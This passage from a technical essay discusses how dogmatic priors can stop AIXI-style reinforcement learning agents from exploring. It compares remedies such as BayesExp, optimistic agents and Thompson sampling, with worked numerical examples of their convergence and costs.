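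A sensible language would still make most individual threats harmless. A threat that takes 20 more bits to describe than the same hypothesis without it has a credence of about one in a million. An agent obeys a threat of credence t only when obeying earns at least a share 1 − t of what it could get by disobeying, so this threat could make it lose at most about a millionth of that amount. But a sensible language would not make AIXI explore enough in general. *AIXIjs* cites a theorem by Laurent Orseau and Jan Leike that for any prior over all computable environments, there is some environment in which the agent's prospects end up permanently 0.5 below the best available.

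Leike and Hutter also describe a machine for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles each action with a random bit before the action takes effect, so every choice looks equally good. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because it has no program shorter than the number of steps in the agent's lifetime.

A measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter also depends on the prior, since it averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, weighted by that prior. AIXI gets the top score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under another prior, AIXI can score close to zero while an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) concludes that claims about the performance of software alone are subjective. That seems too sweeping, since one can still compare two programs on a stated set of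 tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AIXI's optimality more carefully as the highest average reward under its prior, not the highest reward in every environment. An AIXI that obeys a dogma is optimal in this sense under its own dogmatic prior.

### Making the agent experiment

If the agent played B even once by chance, it would learn that the threat was false. Making it play B at random once in every thousand rounds would therefore soon correct its belief. Cohen and colleagues explain that random trials aren't enough in general, because trials that become rarer over time can miss features of an environment that appear even more rarely.

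BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, instead explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which it gradually lowers. With a credence of 0.99 in the threat, finding out whether it is real would yield about 0.08 bits of information on average, so BayesExp plays B once the threshold is low enough. Whatever its prior, its average shortfall from the best available prospects shrinks to zero. A stronger guarantee is that the shortfall itself shrinks to zero. Leike and Hutter listed this as impossible in 2015, but the proof they relied on covers only agents that never choose at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes an agent called Inq that achieves the stronger guarantee with a bounded horizon, and leaves open whether a more far-sighted agent could.

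Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. This is the main weakness of every remedy that forces an agent to explore. An agent that obeys a threat cannot tell whether it is true, so a rule that guarantees the agent will test false threats also guarantees it will test true ones.

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent is immune to dogma for a different reason. It acts on whichever remaining hypothesis allows the most reward, and adding the threat to a hypothesis never increases that reward. The agent therefore plays B at once, whatever weights the prior gives the hypotheses with and without the threat. It would play B just as quickly if the threat were real.

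Leike, Lattimore and colleagues propose a compromise that still uses the agent's credences (*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, 2016). In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts as if that hypothesis were true for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, and then draws again. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's prospects and the best available shrinks to zero in every environment that the prior gives positive weight.

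The prior still affects how long this takes. With a discount factor of 0.99 and stretches that cover 99% of the discounted future, each stretch lasts 459 rounds. The agent has about a 1% chance per stretch of drawing the hypothesis without the threat, so it obeys for an average of 100 stretches, or about 46,000 rounds, before it first plays B. If ε were one in a million, it would obey for about a million stretches. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike and colleagues think a concrete rate is probably impossible without further assumptions.

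Thompson sampling also ignores how much reward an experiment gives up. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm is known to give almost the maximum reward, one of the other arms gives the maximum, and the rest give nothing. Suppose the maximum is 1, the known arm gives 0.995, and there are 100 other arms. An ordinary Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.99 plays the known arm and loses 0.5 over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling tries the other arms one after another until it finds the best, and loses about 50.

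Leike and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per round also vanishes, but their proof assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A real threat of endless loss violates this assumption. If the threat against playing B is real, a Thompson sampling agent has a 50% chance of having triggered it after 70 draws, or about 32,000 rounds, while the dogmatic agent keeps collecting 0.5 a round.
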